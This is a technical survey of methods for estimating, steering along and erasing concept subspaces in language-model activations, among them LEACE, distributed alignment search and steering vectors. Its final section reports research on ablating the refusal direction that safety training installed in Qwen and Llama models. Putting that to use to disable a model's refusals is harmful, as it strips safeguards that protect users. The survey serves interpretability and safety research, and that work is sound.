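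For each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that best promoted the concept's words in each of eight neutral contexts. In most of the models, directions for the same concept from two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2, even in late layers. A direction used in another context kept between 10% and 40% of its alignment with the concept, and less than that in early layers. The best direction therefore depends on the context, but a shared direction could still be useful. If each local direction has a cosine of 0.45 with a common direction and they otherwise differ at random, any two of them will have a cosine of about 0.2.

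Context also limited the effect of steering. If a concept's words have total probability m, the effect of a small step on m is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.5 when m is 0.5 and 0.01 when m is 0.0001. The measured effects followed this pattern. Among contexts where the other factors were favorable, the effect was 95% smaller when √(m(1 − m)) was low. When steering kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%.

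Shafran and Geva used sensitivity to build a better steering vector. They averaged S over a concept's prompts, kept the top 128 eigenvectors, and trained a linear classifier restricted to those directions. Its median steering score was higher than an unrestricted classifier's by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So the unrestricted classifier had put much of its weight on directions that predict the concept but barely affect the output.

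The plain mean difference δ did not need this restriction, because it already lay in more sensitive directions than the classifier did. The restricted classifier often only matched it. This is some of the best evidence from language models for preferring δ to directions chosen to predict a label, such as Σ⁻¹δ.

High sensitivity does not guarantee the right effect, though. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss on a single target word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, with respect to the steering vector. The main term of their curvature matrix is an average of S over prompts. They projected the mean difference onto the 15 directions of greatest curvature and steered with only that projection. Across three models and three layers, the wrong word beat the intended one in 60% to 88% of cases for sentiment and 53%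 to 100% for honest disagreement, the opposite of sycophancy.

Shafran and Geva got better results by keeping the most sensitive directions, while Azizi and colleagues found that the top few were counterproductive. These results are compatible because S measures how much the output changes, but not in what way. The top 15 directions may mostly affect things other than the behavior, while the top 128 can include both kinds. A reversal on nearly every prompt, as happened for honest disagreement in Llama-3.1-8B, also suggests that the top directions do matter but the mean difference has the wrong sign along them. However, the score covers only the first word of a reply, and the count of reversals may include prompts on which the unsteered model already preferred the wrong word. A researcher who wants directions for one behavior should use the gradient of that behavior's score, and use S to check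 for side effects.

### Gradients of a fitted predictor

Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) also use a gradient outer product, but they differentiate a different function. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fit a predictor of a prompt's label to recorded activations. The method starts with M equal to the identity matrix and repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of similar ones. The similarity of activations x and z is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))/L), where L sets how quickly it falls with distance.
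2. Replace M with the average gradient outer product of the fitted predictor.

Directions that influence the prediction get more weight in the next round's distances, and other directions get less. The leading eigenvectors of the final M are the steering directions. Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labeled prompts for a concept.

The gradients don't pass through the language model, so an RFM estimates the central subspace of the label, including any confounding by other token positions. If the fitted predictor is wrong, its gradients will be wrong too. In the parabola example, a perfect predictor would use only X₁, but a smooth predictor fitted to few examples will probably use both coordinates, because a linear function of X₂ also predicts the behavior fairly well.

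The case of two normal classes with the same covariance shows most clearly what an RFM adds to earlier methods. The log-odds of the label are then linear in the activation, with gradient Σ_W⁻¹δ everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient outer product therefore has a single direction, which is Fisher's and the one SIR finds with two slices. If the covariances differ, the gradient varies with the activation, and further eigenvectors appear, as they do in SAVE. An RFM can thus be seen as a flexible way to use both moments without the two distributional conditions, but it relies on a function fitted in thousands of dimensions.

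Wang and colleagues compared an RFM direction with a mean difference in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their target was the kuvasz, a large white dog breed and the hardest of their four classes. A separate classifier recognized 30.5% of the images as kuvasz with the RFM direction, compared with 6.2% with the mean difference. The mean difference also produced many similar dogs standing in profile, while the RFM images had more varied poses.

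The gap is far too large to be sampling noise, but it comes from one class in an image model. The comparison also leaves out the whitened mean difference. Wang and colleagues proved that this direction would do as well as the RFM's if the classes were normal with equal covariances, so the gain may come from whitening alone.

### Learning a subspace by swapping its contents

Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches directly for a subspace that controls the model's behavior, without first describing the activations statistically. It needs pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source that call for different answers, and a matrix R with k orthonormal columns. The model's weights stay frozen.

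1. Run both inputs and record their activations, h_b and h_s.
2. Run the base input again, with h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b) in place of h_b. This copies the source's contents inside the subspace and keeps the base's contents outside it.
3. Measure the loss, usually minus the log-probability of the source's answer.
4. Backpropagate to R, adjust it and make its columns perpendicular again.
5. After training, test R on new pairs, and repeat for several values of k.

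For example, if h_b = (0, 0), h_s = (2, 1) and R is the single column (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h_s - h_b onto R has length 2, so the swapped activation is (1.2, 1.6).

DAS needs no condition on the distribution of X, and its loss is computed from the model's behavior after a full-sized change. But it requires suitable pairs and a training run, and the result can depend on the starting point.

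Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that DAS clearly outperformed the mean difference. In their texts, an object has one color in reality and may have another in a painting, a belief or a memory. They intervened at the object's last mention and counted how often the model's answer switched to the intended color. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along a random direction switched 58.3% of answers, apparently because any direction carries some color information. Swapping along the mean difference also switched 58.3%. DAS reached 88.3% with one dimension, 96.7% with two and 100% with four. In Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, it reached 100% with one dimension.

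The 88.3% result varied between training runs. Over three runs, one dimension averaged 96%, compared with 59% for the mean difference and 56% for a random direction, so the ranking is reliable.

The mean difference was at a disadvantage here because it contrasted real with imagined contexts while four colors varied at random, so anything specific to a color would mostly average out. SIR with one slice per color could have found up to three directions and would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment shows that one mean difference can fail completely on a behavior that a small subspace controls, but not that class means in general would fail.

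A second experiment shows how much the learned subspace depends on the response variable. The model had to name a color and apply a rule, such as giving blue things to Anna and red things to Ben. A subspace trained on the named color changed that color every time and never changed the recipient. One trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the named color 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the color subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

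### How many dimensions the correctness signal needs

Because k is explicit, DAS can also address the structural dimension. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Confidence Manifold* that steering and ablation can't. Successful steering shows that one direction has an effect, but not how many others do. For a yes-or-no concept, removing one direction can make every linear detector fail, even if the mechanism uses eight directions.

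Each training pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer to a question that invites a common misconception. The subspace was trained to flip the prediction of correctness when its contents were swapped between the two answers. The table gives the resulting AUROCs at the best k and at k = 32.

| Model | Best k | AUROC at best k | AUROC at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
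| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models, at the layers tested. The peaks are shallow, and a score can fall at larger k just because a bigger subspace overfits a limited set of pairs. The response variable is a prediction of correctness, so the sweep doesn't count the directions that determine what the model writes. The sweep is good evidence that a small subspace is enough for that prediction, but weaker evidence that no other directions matter.

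The same experiments suggest that the class means accounted for most of the accuracy. Within a small subspace, measuring the distance to the two class means was about as accurate as methods that also model the covariances. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that the classes differ by a shift in the mean. But they had chosen the subspace with partial least squares, which builds its directions from δ and the overall covariance. A direction along which only the class covariances differ was unlikely to be included, so SAVE might still find one.

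### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues raised the main objection to learned subspaces: a swap can change the output through a pathway that the network normally leaves unused. Their toy network has an input x and three hidden units. The first and third copy x, and the second is always zero. The output is

2h₂ + h₃

so the network's real path runs through h₃. The first unit is causally disconnected and the second is dormant.

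With a base input of 0 and a source input of 1, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, as it would for an input of 1, even though h₃ stays at 0. The output changes because the swap uses the variation in the disconnected unit to change the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of a direction and testing what remains. Here that leaves (0, 1, 0), and swapping along it has no effect because h₂ is zero for both inputs. They also suggest comparing how much the two parts vary across ordinary examples. Tanyel and Ayvaz recount a case in which a real model had to choose between two names. Swapping along a learned direction in one feedforward layer reduced the preference for the original name by 46.7%, while swapping that layer's whole output increased it by 8%.

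Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations, including ones that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but credit the examples with moving the field forward.

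Tanyel and Ayvaz's newer results shift the argument from single directions to the training objective. Let c = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of the score. To first order, swapping along a unit vector r changes the score by

(wᵀr)(rᵀc)

and swapping the whole activation changes it by wᵀc. The first expression is large when r has something in common with both w and c. If c = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole swap gives 1, but the direction halfway between w and c gives 1.21. If w = (0, 1), the whole swap gives 0 and the halfway direction still gives 0.5, which is the dormant pathway again. An objective that always rewards a larger effect will therefore choose such a direction whether or not the network uses it.

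In six small models, DAS with its standard objective had a larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Changing only the objective, to match the effect of the whole swap, removed most of the excess. Untrained directions also followed the formula. With one task excluded, the mean difference produced 0.88 times the total effect of the whole swaps, and the average gradient produced 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times that total.

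An effect through a dormant pathway is misleading when the goal is to explain how the model normally computes its answer, but it is still a real effect that can be used for control. In the toy network, the gradient is (0, 2, 1), so most of the readout direction is dormant, yet steering along it works very well. The steered activation may be unlike anything the network ordinarily computes, however, which makes its other effects hard to predict.

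Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that takes little enough compute to run every time. It swaps the whole activation at the same place and measures both the effect of that swap alone and the extra effect it adds to a swap at one other position in the layer. It then compares the larger of these with the effect of the learned subspace. If the subspace's effect is greater, the excess comes from the objective and is no evidence of a better estimate. If the whole swap has no effect, the subspace's effect is no evidence that the network uses that place. Repeating the swap with the later attention weights held at their original values shows how much of the effect depends on redirecting attention. In the six models, holding these weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the whole swaps' effect.

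## Turning the estimate into a steering vector or an ablation

A researcher can measure a behavior in an activation X by computing bᵀX, where b is the estimated direction. The best way to induce the behavior or switch it off also depends on how the rest of the activation usually moves when bᵀX changes, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. Adding or removing b may therefore not be the best intervention.

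### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and then read the weights as a map of the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns. A filter w is a list of weights that turns a recording X into a single number, wᵀX. The corresponding pattern a lists how much each coordinate of X changes when that number rises by one.

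In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The signal reaches only the first sensor, so the pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who mistook the filter for a map of the signal could operate in the wrong place, because the filter gives weight to a sensor that the signal doesn't reach.

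Haufe and colleagues prove that each set of filters has exactly one matching set of patterns. For a single filter, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

This is the slope from a least-squares regression of each coordinate on wᵀX.

In the correlated example from the section on the mean difference, the two coordinates were standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the reply was cheerful when X₁ > 0. The network's filter is b = (1, 0), and the matching pattern is Σb = (1, 0.8), which has the same direction as the raw mean difference δ. In general, δ is the pattern that belongs to the filter Σ⁻¹δ.

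SIR, SAVE, directional regression and gradients all return filters. If η is a leading eigenvector in whitened coordinates, the filter is Σ^(−1/2)η and the pattern is Σ^(1/2)η. With a binary label, SIR gives the filter Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference, and converting it to a pattern gives δ again. A researcher who steers with the pattern therefore gains nothing by whitening the mean difference first. The conversion matters for directions that can't be obtained from δ, such as the extra ones from SAVE or a gradient outer product.

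### The smallest shift that moves the readout

Suppose the behavior depends on the activation only through bᵀX, and we want to raise that number by one. Any vector v with bᵀv = 1 will do it, so we can ask which of them disturbs the activation least. One natural measure is the Mahalanobis length, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. The answer is

v* = Σb / (bᵀΣb)

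To see why, write any other candidate as v* + u, where bᵀu = 0 because both vectors raise the readout by one. The cross term in the squared length is v*ᵀΣ⁻¹u = bᵀu / (bᵀΣb) = 0. The candidate's squared length therefore equals that of v* plus the nonnegative term uᵀΣ⁻¹u.

The best shift is thus the pattern. In the correlated example, the pattern is (1, 0.8), with Mahalanobis length 1.00, while the readout direction (1, 0) has length 1.67. When X₁ is 1, X₂ averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Adding (1, 0) to an average activation leaves X₂ at zero, 1.33 standard deviations below that average, and √(1² + 1.33²) = 1.67. With 100 coordinates that each follow X₁ in this way, the readout direction has length 13.4 and the pattern still has length 1.00.

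The mean difference can steer well without lying in the central subspace, partly because it moves the activation to where cheerful activations usually are, even in coordinates that don't affect the behavior. The later layers then receive an input closer to those they normally receive.

However, the result depends on how length is measured. In Euclidean length, the shortest shift is b, at 1.00, compared with 1.28 for the pattern. An experiment that gives every steering vector the same Euclidean length therefore favors the readout direction, if the researcher has found it.

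The pattern also brings along everything that usually accompanies the behavior. If X₂ tracked how long the reply will be, steering with (1, 0.8) would make replies both more cheerful and longer. To prevent this, the researcher can treat length as a second readout. With the readout directions in the columns of B and the desired shifts in a list c, the least-displacement vector is

v* = ΣB(BᵀΣB)⁻¹c

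For cheerfulness up by one and length unchanged, c = (1, 0) and the vector is (1, 0), at the higher price of 1.67.

Computing a pattern requires multiplying by Σ, which avoids the unstable inverse, but noise in the estimate of Σ still affects the result. If b is known and the data have 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the estimated pattern has an expected cosine of about 0.44 with the true one after 1,000 examples, and 0.84 after 10,000. The examples can be unlabeled, and shrinking the covariance helps here too.

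EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, argued in a blog post that interventions along δ are also worst-case optimal. One such argument considers a linear classifier with weights w that predicts the label with lower logistic loss than a constant predictor. Its average score must be higher for the positive class, so wᵀδ > 0, and adding δ raises its score. Any vector that isn't a positive multiple of δ lowers the score of some classifier that also beats a constant. So δ is the safe choice when all we know is that the network decodes the label linearly and at least somewhat correctly. The argument guarantees nothing if the network's behavior doesn't follow the label.

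### Three ablations of the correlated example

Ordinary ablation, X − r̂r̂ᵀX, uses the same vector to measure the component and to subtract it. In the correlated example, either choice of vector therefore succeeds only partly.

Removing the readout direction turns (X₁, X₂) into (0, X₂). The readout is now constant, so the behavior no longer varies with the prompt. But the original label can still be decoded from X₂, whose sign matches that of X₁ about 80% of the time. If a later layer used X₂ to reconstruct X₁, the behavior could return.

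Removing the raw mean difference leaves only the component along (0.8, −1), which is proportional to 0.8X₁ − X₂. This quantity is uncorrelated with X₁ and, because the activations are normal, also independent of X₁, so no classifier can recover the label from what remains. The readout is now independent of the label too, but it still varies, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Since the reply is cheerful whenever the readout is above zero, half of the replies are still cheerful, though not the same half as before.

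Measuring with the filter and subtracting along the pattern avoids both problems:

X − (1, 0.8)X₁ = (0, X₂ − 0.8X₁)

The readout is constant, and what remains of X₂ is independent of X₁.

| Ablation | Standard deviation of the readout | Best accuracy at recovering the label | Mean squared change to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Readout direction | 0 | 80% | 1.00 |
| Raw mean difference | 0.29 | 50% | 1.78 |
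| Filter and pattern together | 0 | 50% | 1.64 |

### LEACE

The last row of the table is an instance of least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived for labels with any number of classes. Their procedure whitens the activation, projects out the directions in which the whitened class means differ, and undoes the whitening. For a binary label with w = Σ⁻¹δ and overall mean μ, it simplifies to

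r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ)

The formula uses the whitened mean difference, w, to determine how much to remove from each activation, then subtracts that amount along the raw mean difference. Afterward, wᵀx equals its average for every activation, and the two class means are equal. Setting wᵀx to its average usually changes activations less than setting it to zero, because an activation's components can have averages far from zero.

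Such a projection is called oblique, because it moves points along a slanted line instead of perpendicular to the subspace it keeps. Belrose and colleagues point out that equal class means require only that the map send δ to zero. The subspace where the remaining activations land can therefore be chosen using Σ to make the average change smaller. In the correlated example, the average change is 1.64, compared with 1.78 for the orthogonal projection, which earlier work had assumed must change the data least. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine map that makes the class means equal has a smaller mean squared change, and that the same map is optimal for every choice of inner product.

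The guarantee concerns linear prediction. Belrose and colleagues show that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so its overall loss is at least that of always guessing that output.

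They also tested LEACE on language models by erasing part-of-speech information from the input of every layer in turn. The increase in a model's prediction error then measures how much it relies on that information. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. An older method that equalizes the class means without adjusting for correlations raised it to 3.24 bits, and LEACE also did less damage in the other six models. For someone who wants to ablate a behavior without changing the rest of the model, this is the best direct evidence that the covariance matters. They acknowledge that testing a narrower concept would have made the evidence stronger.

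In BERT, an older language model, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time hurt prediction most at layer 11, although linear classifiers detect parts of speech best at earlier layers. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out its weights, removed 360 and still left parts of speech partly decodable.

### What equal class means leave behind

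A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so a guarantee about linear predictors doesn't cover the network. In the symmetric example, where the behavior occurs when |X₁| > 0.6745, both class means are already zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a predictor that squares X₁ still recovers the label perfectly.

LEACE can even increase a behavior. In the earlier example of a model that replies cheerfully to positive reviews or chatty conversations, LEACE makes every reply cheerful, as ordinary ablation of δ does.

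*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a subtler leak. Suppose half the prompts are about food and half about travel, and 80% of the food prompts but only 20% of the travel prompts get cheerful replies. Coordinate X₁ records cheerfulness as +1 or −1, X₂ records topic in the same way (+1 for food), and both have independent noise of variance 1. The mean difference between cheerful and other replies is (2, 1.2), with a nonzero second entry because cheerful replies are more often about food. LEACE leaves only 0.6X₁ − X₂, whose mean is the same for cheerful and other replies overall. Among the food prompts alone, however, the means still differ by 1.2, which is about one standard deviation of the noise in that quantity, compared with two standard deviations along X₁ before the erasure.

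He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If a concept and a task are associated, no erasure can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group while keeping any linear signal about the task. They confirmed the leak in four vision models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in chest X-rays, where a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their remedy, a variant called TC-LEACE, removes the mean differences within each task group. For a behavior associated with topic, this corresponds to removing the mean differences computed within topics, which leaves the topic signal intact.

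The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means and covariance. A linear classifier trained to optimality on those same activations must score an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as He and colleagues note, so that score is no evidence about new prompts. The remaining difference can be large: in the earlier case with 4,096 independent coordinates, where δ had length 4 and was estimated from 500 examples per class, removing the estimated direction leaves the true class means about 2.8 apart.

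If the label is known when the activation is edited, a simpler correction exists. According to a second EleutherAI post, the best edit then subtracts the part of X that a regression on the label predicts. For a binary label Z that equals 1 with probability π, this is

X − δ(Z − π)

which slides each class along δ until both means meet. It needs no inverse covariance and changes nothing within a class. That makes it useful for analyzing a labeled dataset, but less so for a deployed model, which receives prompts without labels. It also leaves the readout free to vary within each class.

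### Matching covariances and whole distributions

The natural next step is to equalize the class covariances as well as the means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes a closed-form map that does this, from a 2024 method by Singh and colleagues. If both classes are normally distributed, the map makes their distributions identical, so no classifier can tell them apart.

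For other shapes, the map leaves some information about the class. In the symmetric example, it scales the firing class by 0.28 so that its variance matches the quiet class. The firing class has no values near zero, so after scaling it still has none between −0.19 and 0.19. About 30% of the quiet examples lie in that gap, where a nonlinear classifier can identify them with certainty. Using a map that treats the classes differently also requires knowing or guessing the class of each new activation.

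The subspace from SAVE or DR provides a way around the missing label. Let the columns of B span the whitened mean difference and the directions of the whitened covariance difference. The many-direction version of LEACE's formula is

r(x) = x − ΣB(BᵀΣB)⁻¹Bᵀ(x − μ)

Ablating the whole subspace sends δ and the covariance difference to zero, so the classes end up with equal means and equal covariances, whatever the shape of their distributions. It applies the same map to every activation. In the symmetric example, it sets X₁ to a constant, which holds the behavior constant and removes all information about the label. However, it removes d directions instead of one. If the covariances differ in every direction, as estimated covariances always do, ablation would remove every direction, so the choice of d from the previous sections matters even more here.

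Saillenfest and Lemberger go further and try to match the whole distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if two distributions are identical. The better version runs LEACE first, because minimizing the distance alone did not reliably remove strong linear signals. They tested it on 768-dimensional BERT representations of short biographies. A nonlinear classifier identified the person's gender 99.4% of the time before erasure and 55.9% after it, when guessing would give 53.5%.

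But the projection kept only 150 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. When Belrose and colleagues removed only linear information about gender from the same kind of data, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Some loss is expected because profession and gender are correlated.

Information theory alone doesn't require such losses. Assuming finitely many representations and no overlap between the classes, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that a representation with no information about a concept A can keep at most H(X | A) of the original information, the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If there are 1,024 equally likely representations, 512 in each class, the limit is 9 of the original 10 bits. Pairing each member of one class with a member of the other and giving both the same code reaches this limit.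 Such a code would be useless to a language model, whose later layers were trained on activations in their usual format. So the practical losses from nonlinear erasure come mostly from keeping the result readable to the model. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept from all nonlinear readers without destroying other information is intractable in general, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

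### Where probing and steering peak

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* is the most careful test so far of whether language models behave like the correlated example. It uses the family of directions (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ, which turns from a filter toward δ as λ grows. The experiment covered 13 values of λ, plus δ itself, in chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

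For truthfulness, the labels marked answers as true or false, and the steering effect was the change in the margin between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, the labels came from reviews, and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words. Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effect, so the comparison held the side effect fixed. The side effect was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences.

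In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering worked best at larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to δ. The table gives the steering effect as a multiple of δ's effect at the same side effect.

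| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

In a sweep over layers, the best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations. But for sentiment, the advantage of intermediate directions over δ disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and shrank in Qwen, when the probe and the steering prompt used the same text.

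The least-displacement argument predicts this result, but the details point to another cause. If side effects grew with Mahalanobis length, a direction tilted toward low-variance coordinates would reach the side-effect limit at a shorter length than δ. In fact, the directions near the probe end could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as δ for the same side effect. They steered poorly because the push had little effect on the behavior. A formula that counts only the component of the push along δ reproduced the shape of all six curves, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. So these networks seem to respond to something closer to δ than to the best probe, which fits Shafran and Geva's finding that the mean difference already lies in more sensitive directions than a trained classifier does.

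The result doesn't refute the theory of the central subspace, because the labels described the text, not the model's output. There were also fewer examples than coordinates, so the directions with small λ are noisy and may be far from the true Σ⁻¹δ. But for these concepts, the experiment does rule out the common practice of using the most accurate probe as a steering vector.

Filters and patterns also transfer differently between models. Suppose a linear map M converts model A's activations into model B's, and N converts them back. A pattern a is a displacement, so it becomes Ma, while a filter w becomes Nᵀw. With these rules, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probe kept. Part of that loss may come from the maps,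 which fitted neutral text better than text about the concepts.

### Perfect detection with little control

In the truthfulness and sentiment experiments, δ was at least a good steering vector. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a case where adding it had the opposite of the intended effect. They asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about matching real things. The model often invented an answer, even though a linear classifier separated the fake from the real with a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. The mean difference δ separated them just as well, but adding it made the model invent answers more often.

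They also built two directions from the matrix that converts the last activation into token scores. Each row of this matrix is the direction that raises one token's score. The "detection" direction was the average row for cautious opening words minus the average row for confident ones. The "intervention" direction was the average row for words that begin a denial minus the average row for words that begin an ordinary answer. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In four models it was between 0.12 and 0.20, and in Gemma it was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning. The mean difference had a cosine of −0.06 with the intervention direction.

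The word lists may explain much of the small positive cosine, which Galeone and colleagues treat as a stable signature of a gap between knowing and acting. "I" and "The" appear in matching roles in the lists, and "It" appears in opposite ones. If all the tokens' rows were perpendicular and equally long, that overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11 in any model.

A low cosine is also weak evidence of a gap. In the example with 100 correlated coordinates, the readout direction and δ are 83 degrees apart as well, yet adding δ controls the behavior perfectly. Galeone and colleagues tested a second behavior, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting. One direction both detected and fully controlled this choice, but it was nearly perpendicular to a direction built from activations. They therefore advise against using the cosine to predict whether a behavior can be steered.

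They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the intervention direction and added the result. On new questions, the share of obvious fakes that the model declined to answer rose from 40% to 73%. For subtler fakes, such as invented treaties, it rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly declined only 1 of 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the rotation helped. In a trial with 20 fake questions, the model declined 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question. The unrotated direction also gave some control in a larger test, where it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

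The mean difference failed because its label recorded whether the thing in the question exists, while the behavior was whether the model declined to answer. This model often answered even when the thing didn't exist. The direction was an accurate pattern for the label, but the readout didn't follow the label, which is the condition that makes δ a safe choice. Comparing fake-entity questions the model declined with those it answered by inventing something would give a mean difference that matches the behavior.

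## Testing whether the subspace controls the behavior

To find out whether a subspace controls a behavior, a researcher has to change activations within it, let the model reply and score the replies. In the experiment on nonexistent places, steering along the mean difference has the opposite of the intended effect, and a researcher could not have learned this from detection accuracy or statistical stability.

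### A test protocol

Seven checks catch most of the ways in which such a test can mislead.

1. Held-out prompts expose overfitting. One set of prompts serves to estimate the subspace, a second to choose the layer, strength and dimension, and a third to report results. With 50 prompts in the third set, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so small differences between settings mean little.
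2. Addition exposes directions that merely accompany the behavior, because adding them does nothing. Ablation exposes missing directions, because the behavior survives. It is worth setting the ablated component to its average as well as to zero. If the average is far from zero, setting the component to zero also shifts activations by a roughly constant amount, which is a form of steering.
3. A sweep over dimension exposes a subspace that is too small or too large. Statistical tests count the directions that the data support, while the sweep counts those that change the replies.
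4. Random subspaces of the same dimension expose effects that any disturbance would have. In the color experiment described earlier, the mean difference did no better than a random direction.
5. A coherence score exposes control by damage. An ablation that turns 60% of replies into gibberish also removes cheerfulness from those replies.
6. Tests of unrelated abilities expose side effects that the target prompts don't show. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, divided the rise in a target word's probability by the change in predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at a late layer of Gemma-2-2B and zero at the middle layer.
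7. Running several estimators on the same data exposes conclusions that depend on the estimator. The plain and whitened mean differences, directional regression and the gradient outer product make a reasonable set. Each needs its own strength, chosen so that all have equal side effects.

The random control in check 4 also has to match the size of the change made by the real ablation. A random five-dimensional subspace of 4,096 coordinates contains on average 5/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it changes the activation by only about 3.5% of its length. An estimated subspace usually contains much more of the squared length. A fairer control is to move each activation in a random direction by the same distance as the real ablation moves it.

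### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (October 2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, combined several of these checks to ask how many directions it takes to control a behavior. Their score for addition, S_add(k), is the share of replies that show the behavior and are coherent after steering within a k-dimensional subspace. Their score for ablation, S_abl(k), is the share that no longer show the behavior and are still coherent. They call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if control improves up to dimension t and then levels off:

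S_add(k + 1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k + 1) ≥ S_abl(k) for k < t
S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t) for k ≥ t

Control also has to be reliable at dimension t, since a curve that stays flat near zero would satisfy both lines.

"Estimating behavior-controlling subspaces with sufficient dimension reduction" applied the definition to two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One is the refusal of harmful requests, which the models learned in safety training. The other follows an instruction to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. For each kind, the paper computed activation differences for 200 pairs of examples and built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions using three methods. The tests used 50 queries per setting, with three sampled replies to each.

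Safety-triggered refusal could be steered with one dimension in both models, which agrees with the earlier finding of Arditi and colleagues. Even five dimensions were not enough to steer instructed refusal. In Llama, the effect of addition leveled off at about three dimensions with one of the three constructions, but ablation had little effect in any setting. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also made many replies incoherent. The subspace for safety-triggered refusal did little to suppress instructed refusal.

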